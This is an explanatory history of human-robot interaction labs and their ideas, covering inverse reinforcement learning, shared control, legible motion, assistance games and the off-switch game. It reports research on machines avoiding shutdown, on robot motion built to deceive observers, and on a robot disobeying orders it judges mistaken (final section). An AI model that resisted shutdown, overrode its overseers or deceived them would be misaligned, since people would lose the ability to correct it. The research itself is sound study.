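# From interactive robotics to AI alignment: the laboratories, their ideas and where their researchers went

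## What interactive robotics studies, and the ideas this history needs

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of robots that act with, near or for people, so its researchers must account for people's goals and reactions. They work on robot arms that hand objects to people, assistive devices, and autonomous cars that share the road with human drivers. They draw on control theory, machine learning and fields that study people. Stanford HAI's *How Do You Build a Better Robot?* (2022) lists cognitive neuroscience, psychology and behavioural economics among the fields behind one Stanford roboticist's work.

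Some of these researchers now lead work on the safety of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Anca Dragan (2023) announced in the talk *Optimized Misalignment* that she was taking leave from her robotics lab at Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Rohin Shah, who worked in Dragan's lab as a student, is introduced by his interviewer Robert Wiblin as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Robot arms and self-driving cars have very little in common with language models, so the researchers' move from one field to the other needs explaining.

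Dragan says the problem was the same all along, and that robots were an "excuse" to work on it early. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture to machine-learning researchers, *What to optimize for*, she traces this to an intuition from graduate school that choosing what a machine should optimise is harder than getting it to optimise. Her accounts don't quite agree on the date. In the 2023 talk, she says she did not worry about objectives at first because the robots "just didn't work". A biography from her years as an assistant professor doesn't mention alignment, whereas a later one calls it a core problem of the lab since its inception. Some of the story may therefore be hindsight, but not much of it, because Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, already wrote that robots should not take their objectives for granted, six years before she moved to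 language models.

Most of this history involves five laboratories. Dragan founded InterACT (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies) at Berkeley, where she joined the faculty in 2015, according to a biography from CIPPRS, a Canadian pattern-recognition society. Dorsa Sadigh leads ILIAD (the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group) at Stanford, Andrea Bajcsy leads the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and Jaime Fisac directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. The Personal Robotics Lab is older. Siddhartha Srinivasa founded it at Carnegie Mellon in 2005, according to his University of Washington page, and took it with him to Washington in 2017.

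### People are not obstacles that move

A conventional robot planner treats everything outside the robot as environment. In the opening lecture of her course *Human Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy explains how a person in that environment differs from an object such as a chair. Both obey the laws of physics, but the person also acts on "hidden internal objectives". A robot can push either one, but it can also influence the person without touching them, by what it appears to be about to do. The person is also a stakeholder, someone who wants to get something out of the robot.

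Autonomous driving shows the problem with leaving this out. Sadigh told Computer Vision News (2021) that work on autonomous cars had long focused mostly on perception and hardly at all on driving next to other people, though she thought this was an understandable place to start. A car built that way predicts where each neighbouring vehicle will go and keeps clear. According to Dragan, such cars may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Human drivers brake when someone starts to merge in front of them, and a planner that doesn't account for this finds no gap.

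*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches. The car that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle merged behind, while the car that modelled the driver's response merged ahead because it predicted that the driver would brake. At an intersection where the car did better if the person went first, it began to back up, which signalled to the driver to go. This behaviour came from the optimisation and had not been programmed. In a driving-simulator study, the new planner earned significantly more reward than the obstacle-avoiding one. That reward measured how well the car met its own objective, and the driver who had to brake may have preferred a different outcome.

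Dragan describes such situations generally as a game between a person and a robot, each with its own objective and neither fully informed about the other's. She gives three reasons for not simply solving the game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two objectives differ there are many equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), and the robot could not determine from a complete list which one the person is playing. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving games.

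So her lab worked with approximations. The crudest assumes that the person shares the robot's objective and will follow the best joint plan, and the robot replans each time the person does something else. The lab tested this with 234 online participants, who divided the stops of a route-planning puzzle with a robot avatar. Teams whose robot replanned finished significantly faster than teams whose robot stuck to its first plan. Another approximation assumes that the person doesn't think ahead. Someone taking a mug from a robot grabs it in whatever way is comfortable now, even if they'll have to twist their arm to put it on the shelf, so the robot offers the mug at an angle where the comfortable grip also works later. A third, used for the merging car, assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and responds as well as possible.

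All of these assume that the robot already has the person's objective. Dragan called them "disappointing" for that reason. Explaining approaches that drop this assumption requires some technical terms.

### A robot that clears a table

Suppose a household robot has to clear a table after dinner. (Srinivasa told ASME, in *Robotic Butler May Help Humanity*, that his team's robot HERB was for "cleaning up tasks" in a real, cluttered kitchen.) The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the positions of the plates, the glasses and the robot's arm. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as gripping a glass. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the robot tries to make the total over time as large as possible. Say the designer writes +5 for every item that leaves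 the table and −1 for every minute that passes.

A *Markov decision process* puts these together. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, so the robot needs no record of how the table came to look as it does. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward,

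E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s and a are the state and action at each step and E is the average over everything that chance may do.

This works if the robot can observe the whole state. But if there is a half-full glass on the table, a camera can't show whether the guest has finished with it. A *partially observable* Markov decision process covers such cases. Part of the state is hidden, and the robot receives observations that are more likely under some hidden states than others. The robot's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible state. This is a technical term and doesn't imply an inner life.

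The policy now has to choose actions based on beliefs, so it can be worth gathering information before acting. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 5 for removing a finished glass, −10 for removing an unfinished one and −1 for asking the guest. If it believes there is a 70% chance that the guest has finished, taking the glass has an average reward of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5. Asking first, and removing the glass only after a yes, averages 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, so the robot should ask. At 95%, taking the glass averages 4.25 and asking averages 3.75, so it should take the glass without asking. The robot asks because of its uncertainty and the stakes, without needing a rule about politeness.

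The most important step for this history is to put the objective itself into the hidden part. In the older picture, the reward function "falls from the sky", as Dragan says in the 2023 talk. The newer picture places it in the person's head and treats whatever the person does or says as an observation of it. The table-clearing robot is then uncertain about what would count as a well-cleared table, as well as about the glass.

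### Choices as evidence

To learn from what people do, the robot needs an assumption that links what they want to how they act. Perfect rationality is the obvious candidate, and it fails badly: if people always chose the best option, a single slip would rule out the true objective for good. The usual replacement is the *noisily rational model*, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

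P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1 and β = 1, the person picks the better one with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. With β = 0 the person chooses at random. With β = 3 the probability is 95%, and as β grows the model approaches perfect rationality. A value difference of 3 with β = 1 also gives 95%, so choices between two options can't by themselves distinguish a careful chooser with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference.

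Dragan's 2017 paper applies the formula to whole sequences of actions, then updates the robot's belief by Bayes' rule. The new belief in each possible objective is proportional to the old belief times the probability of what the person just did under that objective. In the table example, some papers lie beside a plate, and the robot starts with a 50% belief that the person wants to keep them. The person then moves them away from a spill. Moving the papers is worth 1 more than leaving them if the person wants them, and 1 less if the person wants them gone. With β = 1, the person would move them with probability 73% in the first case and 27% in the second, so the robot's belief that the person wants the papers rises to 73%. A second action of the same kind raises it to 88%. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

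Robot planners still use this loop. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), the robot updates its belief after each action the person takes, predicts the person's next moves, computes the probability of a collision and replans.

The model is false. Dragan called it "completely wrong" in 2023, though it can be useful. It fails, for example, on the short-sighted person with the mug, who makes the same mistake every time rather than erring at random. A robot that relied on the formula could conclude that they *like* twisting their arm. The formula has several names, including Boltzmann, Bradley-Terry and Luce-Shepard, and was later used to train language models, where the choice is between two answers.

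### Alignment, and what better optimisation does to a bad objective

AI alignment, in Dragan's later biography, means getting AI agents to do what people actually want. Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, define it more broadly in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (2026), as ensuring that AI behaves in accordance with human values, intentions and ethical principles. They also want it to cover people who never gave the system an instruction. The tools above fit the narrower definition because they assume an identifiable person whose behaviour the machine can observe. Even a car is an awkward case, since serving its passenger somewhat disadvantages everyone else on the road.

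A designer can write down an objective and still get it wrong. Under the earlier reward of +5 per item and −1 per minute, a robot clearing ten items from a table scores 40 by carrying them to the kitchen one by one, which takes ten minutes, and 49 by sweeping them all into the bin, which takes one. A weak planner that only searches over careful pick-and-place motions never finds the second plan, so its designer concludes that the reward function is fine. A stronger planner does find it. The reward function is equally wrong in both cases, but the error only affects the robot's behaviour when the planner optimises well.

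*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, 2018) describes the same thing on the road. As optimisation improved, cars went from too conservative to too aggressive, and their behaviour exposed the incentives in their cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed). The group added a term for the extra cost that the car imposes on another driver, and cars with this term left more space when merging in front of someone. The fix is sensible, but it corrects only one omission that somebody had noticed.

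Dragan's worry came from outside robotics. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls watching DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Winning at Go has an exact definition, but her consulting work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, raised questions without exact answers, such as what passenger comfort is and when a car may cross a double line. She also worried about how a robot told to clean up a room would know to leave a carefully built house of cards standing.

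Language models can now answer that last question, though not through any method from these laboratories. Dragan says in the same talk that Google's model Gemini can infer that the person probably cares about the house of cards. It learned this from human text. Transformer reports in *No, alignment isn't solved* that some safety researchers have become much calmer for this reason. Dragan is still concerned, now because a model's training may reward something other than what it has learned people care about. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human–AI Safety*, give another reason to think robotics still has something to offer. As with the merging car, the consequences of a model's output depend on how people respond to it over time, so nobody can judge the output in isolation.

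Evidence on three questions can show whether the resemblance is deep enough to be useful. What did these groups find out about learning what a person wants? Where did their researchers go? And which ideas and habits did those researchers carry with them that language-model researchers would not have reached on their own?

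## To 2015: inferring people's goals at Carnegie Mellon

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour is older than most of the laboratories in this history. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward function it optimised. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later became Dragan's colleague there.) One use they had in mind was teaching skills to machines. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, illustrates the appeal by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Very few people could write down the answer, even though plenty can demonstrate it by riding.

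### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is hard because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the expert did was optimal. More plausible reward functions can also fit equally well. For example, a commuter who always takes the highway may want to save time, avoid traffic lights or pass a particular bakery.

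Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a further preference for simple rewards, imposed by a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. These choices make the problem easy to compute, but they aren't evidence about the person. Someone's real goals may be complicated, and their second-best option may be nearly as good as the best.

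Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to copy an expert without settling the question. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature of the state s and each w is an unknown weight. Now add up each feature over the expert's whole drive, counting later moments slightly less. The expert's total reward is just the weights times these sums. So a machine whose driving produces the same sums earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are.

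Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is very small. To test it, one of the two researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The driver's priority was to avoid collisions in the "nice" style and to hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" one. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, then the researchers picked a policy by inspection and judged that the algorithm had mimicked all five styles. For the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned driving, and the learned weight on collisions was positive.

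The method therefore copies bad goals as readily as good ones, which is acceptable for a method of imitation. A bigger limitation for a robot meant to help people is that the learned weights are not guaranteed to match the person's true ones, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledged. Two reward functions can produce the same driving on one road and different driving on another. The researchers also had to supply the features, and they left open how a machine might find its own.

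### The maximum-entropy version

At Carnegie Mellon, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for a reward that makes the expert perfect with a probability for every path the expert might have taken. Many probability distributions reproduce the expert's average feature sums. Some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the features can explain. The group chose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. That distribution has the form

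P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ).

Here f(path) lists the feature sums along the path, θ lists the weights, and θ · f(path) is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(path)) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is the noisily rational model applied to whole paths, with β set to 1.

Suppose a driver makes the same trip four times, taking the highway three times and the local road once. If the driver is always optimal, the two routes must be equal in value, and a reward of zero everywhere explains the trips as well as any other. The maximum-entropy model instead infers that the highway is better by some amount w. With w = 0, each route has probability 0.5, and this sequence of trips has probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With w = 10, the local trip is so unlikely that the probability of the sequence falls below 0.01%. The best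 fit is w = 1.1, where the highway has probability 0.75 and the sequence has probability 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 11%.

The general procedure does the same for many features at once. It raises a feature's weight when the person's paths contain more of that feature than the model predicts, lowers it when they contain less, and stops when the amounts match. If each action has only one possible outcome, this search can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

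The ambiguity goes away because different rewards now predict different frequencies, so the data can provide evidence against most of them. This partly depends on setting β to 1, which assumes how careful the driver is, something the choices alone can't show. If every highway trip also avoids the traffic lights, no amount of data from those trips can distinguish the two motives.

A route's predicted probability also depends on whether the model applies randomness to each turn or to the whole route. If three routes are equally good, but one leaves at the first fork and the other two share a road before splitting, a model that applies the exponential formula to each turn gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum-entropy model applies the formula to whole routes, so it gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that in the turn-by-turn model, the best route may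 not be the most probable.

They tested this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best turn-by-turn model gave 77.7%. The improvement over the turn-by-turn model was statistically significant but only about one percentage point.

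For robotics, the more important result was a by-product: the model could also predict where someone was going. If the weights are known and the destination isn't, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each destination from the route so far. A taxi heading west is on a very inefficient route to anywhere in the east, so eastern destinations become improbable before the trip is over. The approach lasted, and in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described a successor that handles chance events more carefully as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

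### Shared control

Dragan was then a doctoral student in Srinivasa's Personal Robotics Lab, and she thanks Ziebart in her thesis as one of her collaborators and mentors. She and Srinivasa applied the destination trick to robot arms that a person steers remotely. Steering an arm this way is tedious because the interface is noisy and limited. If the robot could infer which object the operator wanted, it could do some of the steering itself.

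Engineers had built helpers of this kind since 1963, when one design helped operators turn cranks while handling radioactive material. Most later systems assumed that the robot already knew the goal, or they chose between a few predefined motions. Studies also disagreed about whether users wanted an autonomous robot or manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, described all these systems with one formula:

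robot's next position = (1 − α) × U + α × P.

U is the position the person's input asks for, P is the position the robot predicts the person really wants next, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the robot helps. They described the aim as executing "what the user actually wants rather than what the user commands", which is close to how people later described alignment.

To predict the goal, the robot compares the person's movement so far with efficient movements to each candidate object:

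P(goal | movement) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from here to the goal) / exp(−lowest cost from the start to the goal).

An exact calculation would add up every possible path, as with the taxis, but that is too slow for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa instead used an approximation based on the most efficient path. The formula gives a goal a lower probability if the person's movement so far would be a long detour on the way to it.

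For example, a hand may be reaching for cup A or cup B, each 10 units from the start. Both are equally likely at first, and cost is distance, with β = 1. After the hand has travelled 4 units, 7 remain to A and 9 to B. The score for A is exp(−4 − 7 + 10) = e⁻¹ and the score for B is exp(−4 − 9 + 10) = e⁻³. The odds for A are therefore e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

One simple rule for how much the robot should help is α = 2p − 1, where α is the robot's share of control and p is the probability of the likelier cup. At the start p is 50%, so α is 0 and the person has full control. At 88%, α is 0.76, so the arm mostly moves towards A, but the person's input still counts for about a quarter. If the person wanted B, they will steer away from A. Once 10 units remain to A and 5 to B, the odds are e⁵ to 1 for B, and the robot helps with that cup instead.

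Dragan and Srinivasa arranged other possible rules from timid to aggressive. A timid robot keeps α fairly small even when it is confident, while an aggressive one takes over early. They proved that the person can move the arm out of a standstill except in rare cases, such as when the robot has taken full control and won't move, or when it exactly cancels every input.

Eight students then tested a timid and an aggressive version, steering the arm with their own body movements to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. Some tasks were easy and some were at the limit of what the interface could reach. In half of the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the right goal. In the other half, the robot predicted the closest object, so it was wrong until the person steered the arm closer to the right one. The robot's confidence depended only on the distance to the predicted object, so the study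 tested how much the robot should help and didn't use the probability formula to control the arm.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30 seconds and aggressive help added 19, though the robot was wrong half the time by design. When it was wrong, timid help was significantly better. When the task was hard and the robot was right, every participant was faster with aggressive help. This may explain the earlier disagreement, since the study that favoured autonomy had used harder tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. The 12% chance of error in the cup example would narrowly justify taking over. However, the threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a study of eight students.

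On easy tasks, some people preferred the timid robot even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction and in the user, and on who the user is.

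The researchers also replayed the recorded movements to test the prediction formula on its own. It identified the right object for much more of each movement than a rule that always picks the nearest object. But they also found two problems that later work on alignment would have to face. People steered less precisely when the robot was aggressive, so its help made their movements worse evidence of their goals. Some participants also moved one joint at a time, which no formula based on short paths would predict.

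### Motion that shows its goal

One comment from the students was that help is good if you can tell that the robot is doing the right thing. Here the person has to infer the robot's goal, and Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis, applies the same mathematics in that direction. It distinguishes two properties that people had often confused. *Predictable* motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal:

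P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path).

*Legible* motion lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. It makes P(goal | path so far) high early on. The thesis's method for computing this probability is much like the one in the cup example.

Now suppose the robot reaches for cup A, and B is closer to A than before. Both cups are again 10 units from the start. If the robot moves straight at A, then after 4 units it has 6 left to A and 7 to B, and the observer gives A a probability of 73%. If it swings out on the side away from B, it may have 6.5 left to A and 8.4 to B after the same 4 units, which makes the motion more legible by raising the probability to 87%. But the detour also makes the motion less predictable, because the whole path is now at least 10.5 units long. To someone who already knew the goal, it is only e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.6, times as probable as the straight path.

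Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, tested whether legibility and predictability conflict for real observers. People watched three characters of different complexity, which were a simulated point, the two-armed robot HERB and a human. The experiment confirmed that the two properties can conflict. People also disagreed about what to expect from HERB, so a planner that uses one cost function for every observer will surprise some of them.

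When Dragan and Srinivasa had a planner optimise legibility, it exaggerated its movements to the left or right, as animators do. Like the car that backed up at the intersection, it did this without anyone programming the gesture. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they limited how far the path could stray from the expected one and tested the results on novice users. Legibility increased significantly within the limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became much less confident about the goal. The cup formula wouldn't predict this, because its observer can only choose between A and B and can't conclude that the robot is doing something else.

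A final study had novices share a workspace with the robot. Dragan reports that collaboration went best with legible motion, then with predictable motion, and worst with motion that only reached the goal and avoided collisions. The difference between legible and predictable motion was smaller than the difference between predictable motion and the third kind. A robot that can calculate what people will infer can also mislead them, and the thesis uses the formalism to produce deceptive motion too.

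### What was still missing

In all of this work, the robot considered only a short list of possible goals. Suppose the person in the first cup example wants neither cup and is reaching for a spill in front of A. The probabilities of A and B still have to add up to 100%, so the robot assigns A a probability of 88% and helps the person grasp a cup they don't want. More evidence can raise that probability further, because the formula only compares how well the listed goals fit the evidence.

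The robot's designers also set its objective, which was to help someone grasp an object efficiently, and chose the cost function that defined a good movement. But some of the students valued being in control more than saving a few seconds. The robot could not learn this from them, because it was uncertain only about which object they wanted.

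## 2015–2017: assistance games at Berkeley

At Berkeley, Dragan and her new colleagues made the robot uncertain about the reward function itself, not just about which object a person wanted. In 2016 they described this as a game and showed that, under certain assumptions, such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Most of the later debate is about those assumptions.

### Where the worry about objectives came from

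In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could be disastrous if it had the wrong goal. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns the world into a paper-clip factory. Dragan says in her 2024 talk that she started working on alignment in 2015, right after the book came out.

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 (she dates it to 2015) was then a "holy crap moment" for her. Virtual agents were improving quickly, but her own robots gave her less to worry about. In her first year at Berkeley she appeared on the cover of the magazine *Berkeley Engineer* with a robot that wasn't really pouring coffee into her mug. Behind the scenes, one person poured liquid nitrogen while another blew air.

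Stuart Russell came to the same problem in a different way, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, he was riding the metro to a choir rehearsal when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the quality of human experience. This raised the question of how a machine would know what counted as an improvement. A few months later he talked with Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry, and realised that a machine uncertain about people's preferences could learn them through inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had been working on since 1998.

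Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, and Dragan became one of its principal investigators. According to the acknowledgements in its early papers, the group received money from two organisations concerned with the risks of AI, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute. It also had support from the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and Berkeley's Deep Drive Center.

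By January 2017 Dragan was using robotics as evidence for the worry. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said that AI researchers had always assumed that somebody would know exactly which objective to give a machine. Roboticists had already made similar mistakes. They had defined how a robot should move without accounting for people, and their methods for learning from demonstrations assumed that people demonstrate perfectly. Bostrom and AlphaGo made the problem seem urgent to her, but she already had examples from her own field of what happens when engineers make careless assumptions about people.

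### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with two defects of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copies a person's reward function ends up with the person's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Second, the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn will do other things, such as showing it where the spare coffee is.

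Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human H and a robot R. Its formal definition is

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. Θ is the set of things the human might want, and each θ in Θ determines the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

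The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. Then they receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Researchers now call this kind of game an *assistance game*.

Because the robot's reward is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it. Designers therefore don't have to give the human a bonus for teaching or program the robot to ask questions.

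When two players share a reward but have different information, the time needed to compute their best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "move the papers if you want to keep them, and otherwise leave them". The human's action then gives the coordinator evidence about θ. The new problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ to play optimally.

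However, the coordinator has to choose among a huge number of rules. If the human has 3 actions and there are 10 possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. The human has full information, so a planner can work out her best action for each θ separately, which here means comparing 3 actions 10 times. The method also dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. The general problem is still hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) say in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot can't compute the optimal strategy while it is working with someone.

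The best pair of policies is also hard to put into practice, because the calculation assumes that both players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming a human this way is infeasible, but they thought the solution might help people become better teachers.

### An expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

In their example of teaching, the human makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paper clip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

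If θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average guess of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.

If the human instead makes one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.02 to show her preference, she gains about 4 from what the robot makes. For any θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it is better up to 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would choose one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

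Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot inferred the reward with the maximum-entropy method, then had to collect as much reward as it could from a random starting point. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point in the grid, with random weights between −1 and 1.

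One simulated human behaved as an expert and collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The other chose the path with the highest value of

φ(path) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, φ(path) lists the feature sums the robot sees, and φ_θ lists the sums it would expect from someone with weights θ. The human therefore loses points for a path that suggests the wrong weights, and η sets how much this matters. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visits both good areas.

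They tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random rewards for each number of features. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. Teaching did significantly better on regret and on two measures of how far the inferred reward was from the true one (F > 962 and p < .0001 throughout). This shows that teaching can help a robot that expects expert behaviour. The experiment didn't test whether people teach this way, because the teacher was simulated and knew which learning algorithm the robot used.

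The robot also learned best when it assumed that the human was moderately noisy. It can't learn anything from behaviour it assumes is random, and too many different rewards predict the same path if it assumes the human is perfect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a person giving up some immediate reward to teach the robot resembles the legible motion Dragan had studied earlier. The aim of having a machine learn its whole purpose through such a game came more from Russell.

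### The off switch

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Alignment researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 tried to modify a machine's objective so that it would accept being shut down. At best, their machine was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

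*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead used the robot's uncertainty. The robot has an action in mind and can take it without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. The robot should therefore wait for the human's decision, because waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

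Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4. The same calculation for a more confident robot gives a lower limit:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot should wait if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10p | 40% |
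| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10p | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting can give the robot information that changes its decision, as can asking a guest whether they have finished a glass. For this to work, the robot has to treat the human as someone whose choice depends on what she wants, which is another version of Bajcsy's distinction between a person and a chair. If the robot models her as part of the environment and treats her pressing the switch as random, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

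They also worked out what happens when the human is noisily rational and the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how much more often the human allows the action when its value rises a little. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. Waiting for her decision is attractive if the robot is very uncertain about the action's value and her choices closely follow that value. It is unattractive if the robot is fairly sure and she often overrules it for no good reason. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

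Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies waits more often but is less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

### Should a robot follow orders?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the question from a single switch to a series of orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what it thinks she actually prefers. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best available option.

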